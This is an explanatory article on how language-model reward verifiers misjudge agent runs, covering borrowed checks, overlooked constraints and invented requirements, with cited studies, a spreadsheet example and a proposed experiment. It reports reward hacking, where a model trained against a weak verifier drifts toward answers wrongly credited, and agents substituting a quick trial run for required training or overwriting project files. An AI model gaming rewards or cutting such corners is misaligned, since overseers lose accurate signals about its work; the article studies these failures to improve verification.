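# How LLM reward verifiers misjudge agent runs: checks borrowed from other tasks, overlooked constraints and requirements nobody stated

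## What is a reward verifier, and which three errors are at issue?

A reward verifier is a system that decides whether an AI agent did what its user asked. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks in software by taking actions such as clicking, typing or calling other programs. The verifier takes the instruction (the user's request in words) and the trajectory (the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt) and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use the results to calculate an agent's success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. They also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

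A verifier can misread what happened in a run, or it can read the run correctly but judge it against the wrong requirements. The second kind of error takes three forms: the verifier applies a check from a different task, overlooks a value or scope stated in the instruction, or requires something the user never requested.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the verifier as a function, V: (g, τ) → r. The goal g is in plain language, such as booking the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on a certain day. The trajectory τ is a sequence of screenshots and actions, from a few steps to hundreds. The result r can be as simple as 0 or 1, but Rosset and colleagues argue for two separate scores. The outcome score measures whether the user's goal was reached, and the process score measures how well the agent carried out the steps.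 An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets the full process score and an outcome score of zero.

A short script can check some tasks without a language model, for example by opening a spreadsheet file and reading a cell's number format. But somebody has to write that script, usually one per task, and Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSReward* why this does not scale. Hand-written checkers cover only a small set of curated tasks, and they cannot run on trajectories collected earlier, which have no live software left to inspect. Many real requests also have no outcome that a rule could test. Human labelling is too slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human work labelling 1,019 trajectories, while they estimate that one modest round of training needs 51,200 verdicts.

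Hand-written checking programs can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the programs for 267 tasks from published agent benchmarks and removed 45 tasks with confirmed defects. In 35 of those, the defect was the same, a parser that counted skipped tests as passed. The case for using a language model as a verifier rests on its price and the range of tasks it can check, and doesn't require it to be more accurate than a good script.

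### From instruction to verdict

Every verifier has to derive checks from the instruction, find evidence for each one, and combine the results into a verdict. A check is one condition to test, and the list of checks is called the rubric.

Verifiers differ a good deal in how they derive their checks. In Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, one model call writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before any model sees the trajectory. When an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, the model tailored the checks to what the agent had already done. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) accept that risk in *VeriCUA*, where the judge (the language model that gives the verdict) receives the agent's action history and latest screenshots before writing three to five checks. The evaluator that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, has no rubric. It receives screenshots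 and the agent's final answer and returns a verdict, so its checks stay implicit.

A verifier also has to select its evidence, because a long trajectory holds more than a judge can weigh at once. WebVoyager's evaluator gets the screenshots but no list of the agent's actions. WebJudge, another verifier for web tasks, gets the full list of actions and the screenshots most relevant to the task, but not the agent's final answer. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to every check and keeps the top few for each. If the task is to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon, the early screenshots concern the magazine's choice and the late ones concern the purchase. A judge that looked only at the end of the run could not tell whether the agent bought the right product.

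The rule for combining the results of the checks changes what the verdict means. Wang and colleagues use a strict rule, under which their judge marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run succeeds only if every check is satisfied, and one violation makes it a failure. An alternative is to average the results. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules for written answers rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Let Y₁ to Yₖ stand for the K requirements, each 1 if met and 0 if not.

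- Strict success: S = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₖ
- Partial credit: P = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ) / K

In their example, a prompt requires an answer to have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three conditions scores 0 under the strict rule and 2/3 under the average. Dash and colleagues call the difference P − S the relaxation gap. They treat strict success as the true target and partial credit as a concession that may make training easier.

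Rosset and colleagues also calculate their process score as an average, weighted by points. They divide the points earned by the points available, counting only the checks that apply. For an instruction like "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic", only one of the two purchases will be relevant, so the check for the other is left out of both totals. They judge the outcome separately, deciding yes or no whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

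### Reading the record or inspecting the software

Most verifiers are passive, meaning they only read the trajectory. That leaves gaps, because a screenshot shows only what was on the screen. If an agent edits a document and clicks "save", the record may never show what the saved file contains. A proactive verifier gathers the missing evidence itself. In Wang and colleagues' design, the judge passes any unresolved checks to a second model, the probe, which operates the live software after the agent has finished and reports back. In one of their cases, the verdict depended on whether a setting called Presenter Console was disabled. The recorded run never showed the setting, but the probe found it in two steps under the options menu.

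On tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, up to two rounds of probing raised their trained judge's agreement with the benchmark's own checking programs from 74.09 to 82.00 percent of verdicts. The lower figure may somewhat understate the accuracy of passive verification, since they had trained this judge to use a probe and then took the probe away. Proactive verification also requires the software to be still running in the state the agent left it, and probing can itself change that state.

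Another limit matters more here. A probe provides better evidence for the checks it is given, but it cannot establish whether they are the right checks. If it is used to check whether a header is bold, it will return a correct answer even if the user never mentioned bold. Wang and colleagues try to address this by telling the judge model in its prompt "do not add unrelated or overly strict criteria".

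### Requirements made and checks applied

The three errors are easiest to define by comparing two sets. Call R the set of requirements that the instruction makes, and C the set of checks that the verifier applies. In a sound verifier the two match. They can fail to match in these ways:

- **Extra checks.** C contains a condition with no counterpart in R. If the condition fits some other task and has strayed into this one, it is a transferred check. If the judge made it up, it is an unstated requirement.
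- **Missing checks.** R contains a requirement that nothing in C tests.
- **Loosened checks.** C does test the requirement, but in a form that lets through runs which violate it.

Missing and loosened checks both count as overlooked constraints, because in either case the user's instruction stated a value or a scope that the verifier did not enforce.

A check can also be too narrow. Yin and colleagues had language models write checking programs, including one for a task about three office items. The program identified office items using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Such a check belongs with the extras because it requires items to be on the list, which the instruction does not.

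The comparison with R is an explanatory device. No verifier stores a copy of R, and people can disagree about what belongs in it. For example, someone has to decide whether a request to reformat some cells also requires the agent to save the file before calling a check on the saved file right or superfluous. The comparison works well for clear cases, though, and people who build verifiers reason in much the same terms. Yin and colleagues define an "unjustified check" as a condition that the instruction, the tool definitions and the rules of the environment do not require, and that rejects solutions they permit. Rosset and colleagues use "phantom criteria" for requirements that a model invents when it writes a rubric. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says both that a verifier should enforce what the task requires without imposing unstated constraints and that incomplete checks can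 reward partial solutions.

Loosening is the hardest of these mismatches to spot, because the rubric looks complete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion and a panel of three other judges did not. In 36.0 percent, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted it as met when only some of them were. In 29.4 percent, the verifier matched at the wrong level of detail, for instance by accepting an answer on the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim. Both are loosened checks in the sense used here. In the remaining 34.6 percent, the verifier treated something absent or unstated as meeting the requirement. These cases are borderline between loosened checks and errors about evidence. A language model did the sorting, so the shares are approximate.

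A verifier can check the right requirements and still misread the evidence. Suppose the instruction rules out decimals, the verifier tests for decimals, and the judge reads "€1,200.00" in a blurry screenshot as "€1,200". R and C match, but the verdict is wrong. The same can happen when the judge trusts the agent's account of what it did. Sun and colleagues found this to be common. When they removed the agent's written reasoning and actions from the judge's input, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, whereas a different choice of screenshots moved it by less than half a point. One way to tell errors of perception from errors about requirements is to imagine that the judge had perfect evidence. Only the errors about requirements would remain, since the judge would still be testing the wrong thing. In practice, telling them apart requires reading the checks the judge wrote down, because the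 verdict alone rarely shows which error occurred.

### A spreadsheet example

The invented instruction "On sheet Q3, show cells B2 to B20 in euros with no decimals" has four requirements. The change must be on sheet Q3, it must cover all nineteen cells from B2 to B20, the cells must show euros, and they must show no decimals.

A verifier can wrongly judge such a run successful, which is a false acceptance (or false positive), or wrongly judge it failed, which is a false rejection (or false negative). In the table, we assume that the judge reads the evidence correctly and that every check must pass.

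| What the verifier applies | A run it misjudges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four requirements, plus a transferred check: the sheet has been exported as a PDF | All nineteen cells correct, no PDF | False rejection |
| An overlooked constraint: the right format in B2 to B10 is enough | B2 to B10 correct, B11 to B20 untouched | False acceptance |
| The four requirements, plus an unstated requirement: the header row is bold | All nineteen cells correct, header in plain type | False rejection |
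| The PDF check *in place of* the checks on euros and decimals | PDF exported, cells still in dollars | False acceptance |
| The same | All nineteen cells correct, no PDF | False rejection |

The PDF check would make sense for an instruction to send the quarterly figures to a client, but here it is left over from another task. The bold header check was not carried over in this way and may simply reflect the judge's general standard for a tidy sheet. The two errors look the same in the verdict, so telling them apart requires tracing where each check came from.

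The pattern in the table follows from comparing the verifier's checks with R. If the verifier applies everything in R and something more, it accepts fewer runs than it should, so it can only err by false rejection. Leaving out or loosening a requirement makes it accept more runs than it should, so the only possible error is false acceptance. A borrowed check that replaces the right one can cause both errors, because it adds one condition and removes another. This is worse than adding a borrowed check to the right ones, because an agent trained on the resulting verdicts would be rewarded for exporting PDFs, whatever the cells looked like.

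When the score is an average of the checks, however, extra checks that are hard to pass make false rejection more likely, and extra checks that are easy to pass make false acceptance more likely. Suppose an agent gets the sheet, the range and the currency right but leaves the decimals in. With four equal checks, it scores 3/4, or 0.75. Adding an unnecessary check that almost any run would pass, such as whether the workbook is open, raises the score to 4/5, or 0.80. Rosset and colleagues count a rubric score of 0.8 or more as a success for process, so the extra check turns a failed run into a successful one.

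A bad check can also go unnoticed because it does no visible harm. If the header in the file was bold from the start, every run passes the bold-header check. If an agent leaves the cells in dollars and the header plain, the verifier rightly rejects the run but may cite the header among its reasons. Yin and colleagues note of their own material that a correct rejection does not justify the check that produced it. Exposing a superfluous check requires a run that satisfies the instruction but varies in some other respect. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, applies this idea in its prompt, which tells the model to consider whether each check would still pass a correct result written in a different but equivalent way. A check that looks for the letters "EUR" in the cells would fail this test because it would reject "€", which is equally correct.

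Whether a verifier more often accepts bad runs or rejects good ones depends on the kind of verifier. Across the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues compared, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one among the strongest judges. Most of the wrong acceptances were incomplete tasks that the judge took for complete ones. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this to trust in the agent's own account, which is an error about evidence. Overlooked constraints could lead to the same mistake, and their count does not separate the two causes. The checking programs in the study by Yin and colleagues more often erred by rejecting valid solutions. All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, and even the most accepting model's programs passed only 70.2 percent of the valid solutions. This is probably because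 a program must allow for every legitimate way to do the task, while a judge has to assess only one run.

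## How do checks from one task end up in the verdict on another?

Besides the instruction and the trajectory, a judge's prompt usually contains general rules, and it may contain worked examples or notes from earlier tasks. The judge's training also affects what it tends to check. Any of these can supply a check that was right for some other task. If no step compares that check with the current instruction, it ends up in the verdict.

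### Worked examples in the prompt

Developers often show a model a few solved examples to teach it the format they want, which is called few-shot prompting. In one version of VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues put two examples before every task, each pairing an instruction with a list of suitable checks. They chose the two examples once for each benchmark, so the judge gets the same ones whether the task is to edit a slide or change a system setting.

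In one of the OSWorld examples, the agent has to add speaking notes to the remaining slides of a presentation. One of the four checks is that the file has been saved, although the request doesn't mention saving. In an example for WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of web tasks, the agent has to find how many reviews a shop received in April 2023. The first check is that the filter for April is applied and visible on the page. An agent that counted the April reviews in an unfiltered list could get the right number but would fail that check. A judge that applies the same pattern to other counting tasks will reject agents that reach the right answer in a different way.

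The text that introduces the examples warns the judge that they are unrelated to the current task and that it should not infer their outcomes. This guards against borrowed evidence and verdicts, but the only protection against borrowed checks is the prompt's general line about unrelated or overly strict criteria. The judge has to apply that line to its own checks while writing them, and no separate step compares the finished list with the instruction. In later rounds, after the probe has gathered more evidence, the prompt tells the judge to keep the wording of its checks unchanged, so a check borrowed in the first round stays until the verdict.

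Wang and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with the benchmarks' own checking programs, with and without the two examples. The table gives percentages of verdicts, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Benchmark | Trajectories | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 414 | 81.88 → 81.40 (−0.48) | 75.85 → 77.05 (+1.20) |
| MobileWorld (phone) | 100 | 64.00 → 66.25 (+2.25) | 74.00 → 70.25 (−3.75) |
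| WebArena-Verified (web) | 100 | 58.50 → 58.50 (0) | 59.00 → 58.50 (−0.50) |
| Average of the three | | 68.13 → 68.72 (+0.59) | 69.62 → 68.60 (−1.02) |

The phone examples helped one judge and hurt the other, and the desktop examples had the opposite effect on each. The changes are also small, and chance could account for much of them. Each judge assessed every trajectory four times, giving 400 verdicts on MobileWorld, so the largest change in the table is a net loss of 15 verdicts.

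The figures do not show whether either judge borrowed a check, because agreement depends only on the verdicts. Kimi's loss on MobileWorld could just as easily come from a longer prompt or a general shift in strictness. GPT-5.4 could have borrowed checks even though its score on WebArena-Verified stayed at 58.50, since the examples may have corrected some verdicts and made the same number of others wrong.

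The comparison has another weakness for this purpose. The judge's standing prompt already contains a worked example, so the experiment compares one example with three. The task in that worked example is to change a document's title and save the file, and one of its three checks is that the change was saved. This could lead the judge to check for saved files in both conditions.

### Retrieved memories and verification skills

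A system can also pick material for each task from a store of past experience, instead of using examples fixed in advance. The most detailed evidence on how this goes wrong concerns agents rather than judges. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of coding task. For each of six benchmarks, they built a pool of memories from the others. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and gave the agent the three memories closest to its task or to its own short plan for solving it.

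On average the memories helped. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 52.3 to 56.0 percent when the memories were short general lessons. But some tasks went the other way, with the agent succeeding without memories and failing with them. Kim and colleagues sorted these failures into three categories, without reporting how many fell into each:

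- **Misleading anchors.** A memory looks similar to the current task but has a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- **False confidence from verification memories.** The agent relies on superficial tests of its own work, takes them as proof, and misses part of the specification.
- **Misapplied good practice.** A routine that worked before overrides what the new task requires.

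In one case, the agent had to complete an existing C++ project. It had retrieved a memory about creating a single R file and followed that memory's pattern of writing files from scratch, overwriting the project's files without checking how they were organised. In another case, the agent had to train five models to navigate a maze. A memory contained advice to check that the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive run, and the agent used this advice to justify a quick trial run instead of the full training.

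The effect of memory depended on how specific it was. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raw logs of earlier commands lowered the agent's success rate from 31.5 to 27.0 percent, while general lessons raised it to 36.0 percent. A log contains file names, commands and settings from the old task, and the agent may copy them along with the useful part.

The system should have tested relevance at retrieval, but it tested similarity, and two tasks can use the same words and need different things. Replacing the similarity score with a language model's choice did not help in a study by Kim and colleagues. When a model chose the three most helpful memories from twenty candidates, the average over three benchmarks was 59.8 percent, compared with 63.0 for plain similarity and 58.4 for no memories. Having a model rewrite the memories to suit the task gave 60.8. Their explanation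 is that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what information an agent will need. The choice might be easier for a judge, which sees the finished run.

These results may not all carry over to judges equally well. If a judge relied on a misleading anchor or misapplied a routine, that would be a transferred check in the strict sense. False confidence fits less well, because an agent that accepts a superficial test has relaxed a requirement rather than added one. A coding agent that runs an unsuitable command often gets an error message and can try something else, whereas a judge that applies an unsuitable check gets no such signal. The judge's mistake may therefore be more likely to survive, although this is an inference rather than a measured result.

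*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) gave a verifier a library of "skills", each of which describes a common failure and how to check for it. One skill is to test whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Another is to check sign conventions, such as whether a workbook records costs as negative numbers. These skills help when several attempts at a task share a mistake, because comparing the attempts will not reveal it. By design, the library excludes answers to particular tasks, which prevents the crudest form of borrowing between tasks.

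The model chooses which claims to examine and which checks to run, so whether a check is relevant depends on its judgment. If a user's workbook records costs as positive numbers throughout, a verifier that checks for negative ones will wrongly report an error. Across five benchmarks and two models, choosing among ten attempts with VeriHarness raised the average score by more than four points over a single attempt. A verifier with the same tools but without the skills and the checking procedure got only about half of that gain. Some skills may still have been misapplied despite the average gain, just as the coding agents improved on average while failing tasks they had previously solved.

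*Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system whose verifier uses stored verification skills, each with a condition for when it applies. The verifier retrieves a skill at the start of a sub-task, based on the sub-task's description, the current scene and the record of what has happened so far. It then assesses progress at regular intervals until the sub-task ends, so retrieving the wrong skill could distort several assessments in a row.

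### Fixed rules written for one kind of task

A borrowed check can come from an example, a memory or a permanent rule in the verifier's prompt. Such a rule suits most of the tasks its author had in mind. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the verifier's work among four roles, each filled by a language model with its own prompt. A selector picks the important steps of the run and states what each should have achieved. A second model compares the screenshots before and after each of these steps. A reviewer then looks for risks the others missed, and a judge gives the verdict. *OS-Themis* uses the same prompts for tasks on Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web.

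The reviewer's prompt tells it to look for missing required actions, such as pressing Save, Submit or Confirm, but the reviewer has to decide which actions a task requires. It must also return at least one issue whenever there is any ambiguity or risk, and a low-risk reminder even when it is confident that nothing is wrong. These rules suit a web form or a text document better than an app that saves automatically or a request to write an email and leave it as a draft.

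The judge's prompt contains a more rigid rule. Some agents deliver an answer through a function call, code that ends the run and passes the answer along. If the task is a question and the agent answers in plain text instead, the judge must record a format failure and may not pass the run. This condition comes from the software around certain agents rather than from anything an ordinary user would ask for, and it would fail a correct answer from an agent built differently.

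Li and colleagues developed their prompts by testing them, mainly with Qwen3-VL models, and revising them after errors. This is a sensible method, but it can turn a correction for one group of tasks into a rule for all of them. The best time to test whether a correction is relevant to other tasks is when the developer generalises it, because afterwards only the model applying the rule can detect that it doesn't fit.

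They also measured the reviewer's contribution on 1,409 runs, 700 of which were successful. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepted.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 86.9 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| Reviewer that gives suggestions | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| Reviewer that looks for flaws | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 |

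These percentages imply that the flaw-seeking reviewer prevented about 58 false acceptances and caused about 43 additional false rejections. Li and colleagues chose this version because they consider false acceptances more dangerous in training. In one of their cases, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to a note but typed "Hello, world!". The reviewer caught the lower-case letter, which the other roles had missed.

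Li and colleagues do not break down the 43 additional rejections by cause. Some may come from a rule about saving that didn't apply, others from an invented requirement or a misread screenshot. The result shows that a fixed, suspicious reviewer rejects some good runs, and borrowed checks would do the same.

When Li and colleagues ran their verifier on AgentRewardBench, a separate collection of web runs, its best recall was only 54.4 percent. They give two reasons: the collection contains far more failures than successes, and many of its successful runs come from an agent that recorded its actions without any explicit reasoning. The imbalance can't lower recall by itself, since recall counts only successful runs. The second explanation is more plausible, and it implies that the verifier had come to depend on explicit reasoning in the record. It would then have carried over an assumption about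 what a run looks like, though not necessarily a check from another task.

The final judge in this design can at least ignore an irrelevant condition. When Li and colleagues removed the judge and required every selected step to pass, recall fell to 5.0 percent. Agents often fail an intermediate step and still finish the task, so most of those steps were poor tests of the outcome. A verifier that requires every check to pass and has no final judge is much more likely to reject a successful run because of a single irrelevant check.

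Rules that apply only to certain types of task partly solve this problem, but the judge may apply the rule for the wrong type. The judge's prompt in VeriCUA lists eight types of task and what to look for in each. The agent's reply must contain the answer if the task is a request for information, but a reply usually isn't needed for navigation, where the user wants to reach a certain page. "Find the cheapest flight to Boston" could be either. The judge doesn't have to state which type it has chosen, so if it applies the wrong rule, the reader can only infer this from the checks.

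### Training on a narrow set of tasks

A judge can learn a borrowed check during training, even if the check appears nowhere in its prompt. Wang and colleagues' training procedure shows how this could happen. They had Kimi K2.6 verify desktop runs and kept the records whose final verdict matched that of the benchmark's checking program. About 1,270 of these records became examples for a smaller judge to imitate. A record that reached the right verdict but included an unnecessary check would pass this filter, and the smaller judge would learn that check too.

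The reinforcement learning that followed used 280 tasks, all from OSWorld. The reward favored correct verdicts and discouraged unnecessary use of the probe, but it did not depend on whether the instruction justified each check. Suppose nearly every successful training run ended with a saved file. A judge that always checked for one would lose almost no reward in training, and would make mistakes only on tasks where saving is irrelevant. The checks should have been tested for relevance when the records were selected, or training should have included tasks on which this habit leads to a wrong verdict.

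The evidence that this happens is thin. Training improved Wang and colleagues' judge by 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and 1.25 on WebArena-Verified, so what it learned carried over to new software but helped less there. Habits learned on desktop tasks could explain part of the difference, but so could harder tasks or a less capable probe. When Li and colleagues tested SEAgent, a separately trained critic, on their own collection of runs, it accepted only 26.1 percent of the successful ones. Learned checks that don't fit could cause that many rejections, but so could misreading the screenshots.

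### An experiment that would count borrowed checks

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues label checks by where they came from, so their results cannot give a rate of borrowing. A controlled experiment could. It would give the same judge the same trajectory several times and change only the example in the prompt:

- no example, with the one in the standing prompt also removed;
- an unrelated example whose checks include a marker, such as "the file has been saved", that the current instruction does not require;
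- a related example, from the same application as the current task, with the same marker;
- an unrelated example of equal length without the marker, to separate the effect of the check from that of a longer prompt.

The condition without an example matters most, because a judge may add a check for a saved file without seeing one in an example. Let p₀ be the share of assessments in which the judge writes the marker check with no example, and p₁ the share after it sees the marker in an example. The borrowing caused by the example is p₁ − p₀. If the judge requires a saved file in 10 percent of assessments without the example and 25 percent with it, the example accounts for 15 percentage points. In the other 10 percent, the judge would have imposed this unstated requirement anyway. Comparing the related and unrelated examples would show whether superficial similarity makes copying more likely,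 as the misleading anchors in coding agents suggest.

The set of runs must include successful runs that fail the marker check, such as one where the agent correctly changes a system setting but leaves an unrelated document unsaved. People who don't know which example the judge saw should decide whether the instruction requires each check. The judge should assess each run several times per condition, since its output varies between attempts, and it should work from fixed evidence without a live probe.

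Under a strict rule like VeriCUA's, the marker check's effect on the verdict is easy to calculate by deleting the check and applying the rule again. If a failure becomes a success, the borrowed check caused the rejection.

The same design would work for the other routes. For stored skills, the experimenter would swap the retrieved skill. For fixed rules, the experimenter would delete one rule, such as the demand for a function call, and judge the same runs again. Testing the effect of training would take more work, because it requires two judges trained on task sets that differ in how often saving matters.

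## Why do judges miss values and scopes that the instruction states?

A judge that borrows no checks from other tasks can still approve a run that ignored part of the instruction. It may accept a run that meets only part of a requirement or delivers something close to what the user asked for. It may also treat a search filter as proof that the result is correct, or check only a few cases when the instruction says "every".

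### Part of a requirement accepted as the whole

Many instructions put several conditions in one sentence. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) describes a shopping task to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind with a certain attribute. The agent searched for the product's name, clicked the first result and put it in the cart. The judge approved the run, although the agent had not filtered or sorted the results or completed the checkout.

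If the judge treats such a sentence as a single check, it gives one answer to four questions: whether the product is the right kind, whether it has the attribute, whether it is the cheapest, and whether the agent bought it. The easiest thing to see is that the right kind of product is in the cart, and the judge probably passes the whole check on that basis.

Sometimes a run like this succeeds by luck. Andrade and colleagues note that a benchmark's checking program will pass an agent that buys the first result if that result happens to be the cheapest. A judge that approves the run is then right about the outcome, but it hasn't checked the price, so it would approve the same behaviour if the first result were the most expensive.

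### Something similar accepted as the right thing

A judge can also accept something that only resembles what the user named, or test for it when writing the checks. Rosset and colleagues had an AI research agent improve the prompts of their Universal Verifier, and it corrected rubrics that tested the wrong quantity. The research agent's example was a question about how many people work remotely, for which the rubric tested the number of remote job postings. An agent being judged would pass that rubric by reporting the number of postings.

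A person or model scoring a run can also miss a stated value by applying a clear requirement loosely. One task in AgentRewardBench asks the agent to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot. The agent opened an item with a phone screenshot instead, but the human annotators labelled the run a success. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues found this case when re-examining 30 runs that the annotators had labelled successful. The expert rejected eight of the 30 using the team's own guidelines for outcomes, which other people might apply less strictly.

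### A filter taken as proof of the result

The clearest examples of this mistake come from human judges. Rosset and colleagues hired annotators to judge 106 web runs, first on their own and then after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. One annotator described several cases in which the verifier changed their mind.

In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It correctly filtered for certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles and sorted them by price from low to high. The annotator trusted the result because the setup was correct. The verifier found a cheaper car still visible in the filtered list, so the agent had chosen the wrong one.

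In another case, the user wanted a weekly house-cleaning service. The agent selected a "weekly" filter on one platform, and the annotator counted the requirement as met. But the agent recommended a provider from a different source, and nothing in the run confirmed that this provider offered weekly cleaning.

In both cases the human missed the constraint and the model caught it, so humans make this mistake too. A filter only limits which listings the agent can choose from, so the agent can still pick any of them or give a final answer that isn't on the list.

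The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6 percent) after seeing the verifier's reasons, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. In some cases they may have deferred to a detailed written verdict. But the annotator quoted above went back to the screenshots in at least one case, about UPS pick-up points. The agent had listed services that no screenshot showed, and the annotator had credited them from general knowledge because they sounded like normal UPS services.

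Checking for a filter can also lead a judge to reject a correct run. One worked example in Wang and colleagues' judge prompt requires a visible filter for April, so a judge following it would reject an agent that correctly counted the April reviews in an unfiltered list. Because a filter is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct result, a judge that checks only the filter can accept wrong results and reject correct ones.

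### "Every" tested on a few cases

A requirement that uses a word such as "every", "all" or "only" covers many cases. Testing each one takes effort, so whoever writes the checks is tempted to test only a sample.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 desktop tasks with checks written as code. In one, the agent must compute sales commissions for all 20 records in a spreadsheet. The paper's representative checks for this task cover the formulas in the first data row and the values for a low, a middle and a high seller. The full set may cover more, but an agent that got only those rows right would pass the listed checks.

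The chance of missing an error this way is easy to calculate if the sample is random. With n cases, of which m are wrong, a sample of k cases contains none of the wrong ones with probability

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If five of 20 records are wrong and the verifier tests three, it misses the problem 40 percent of the time. If one record is wrong, it misses it 85 percent of the time. Real errors are rarely random, which can make things worse. An agent that stops early leaves the last rows empty, and a check on the first rows will never find them.

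Checking a total can catch errors that checking a sample misses. Another task in *OpenComputer* asks the agent to edit a score for piano and strings by putting staccato marks, which tell the player to shorten a note, on all four cello notes in measure 4 "and nowhere else". The listed checks test whether measure 4 contains staccato marks and whether the whole score contains exactly four. A run that marked three notes or five would fail, but one that put the four marks on the violin's notes in measure 4 would pass, because neither check names the instrument.

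Judges can also miss the scope implied by a superlative. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a question about the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. The conference has two divisions, and the agent looked at only one. "Highest-ranked" means higher than every other team in the conference, so a judge has to check which teams the agent compared. The Universal Verifier's instructions count checking only one division as a failure, even if no screenshot contradicts the answer.

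### How common each failure is

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by a team at Scale AI, gives the largest count of such failures. It covers written answers to medical and science questions, so its figures apply to agents only by analogy.

The team's four main training runs all started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the same settings. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run got its rewards from a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met.

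A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, took no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on 300 fixed prompts in each field and looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous test. A new credit counted as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. The team then calculated an exploitation rate:

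exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Over the four runs, the weak verifier produced roughly seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one.

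The gap was smaller before training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and 19.8 percent of the science criteria, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 percent for the strong one. The two measures are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests that training pushed the model toward answers that the weak verifier wrongly credits.

The three classes into which the team sorted these incorrect credits, already mentioned above, each have two subtypes.

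| Class | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | One of several conditions missing (32.9%); too few items (about 3%) |
| The verifier treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Claim inferred from context (17.9%); reason or qualifier missing (16.6%) |
| The verifier matches at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | Right topic, wrong claim (21.1%); related concept accepted (about 8%) |

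The most common subtype occurred even though the grading prompt told every verifier to fail a criterion if any part of it was unmet. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by words such as "for example", where one item is enough. A verifier that also applied this exception to lists of required items would make this mistake, although the team did not test that explanation. Overload from grading a whole rubric in one call seems a less likely cause. When the team had models grade each criterion separately on a set of medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

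For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier had failed. The team prompted it to leave out the subject matter and describe only the structure of the failure. They grouped these sentences into the six subtypes, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to one of them.

The mix of classes was nearly the same for the weak and the strong verifier, for the two fields, and for early and late training. The team concludes that the classes reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and their biases could have made the mixes look more alike than they were.

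The panel can be wrong too, which matters most for the strong verifier. The team compared all the models with human experts using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. It therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of the credits the panel marked incorrect may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against it is stronger.

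The same study also found a problem in the rubrics themselves, which a more careful verifier could not fix. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent went to correctness or to things the answer must avoid. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Much of the decline was in conciseness and relevance, which are not values stated in an instruction. But a rubric with the same imbalance would also be a poor test of an instruction containing "only" or "nowhere else".

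### Agreement bias

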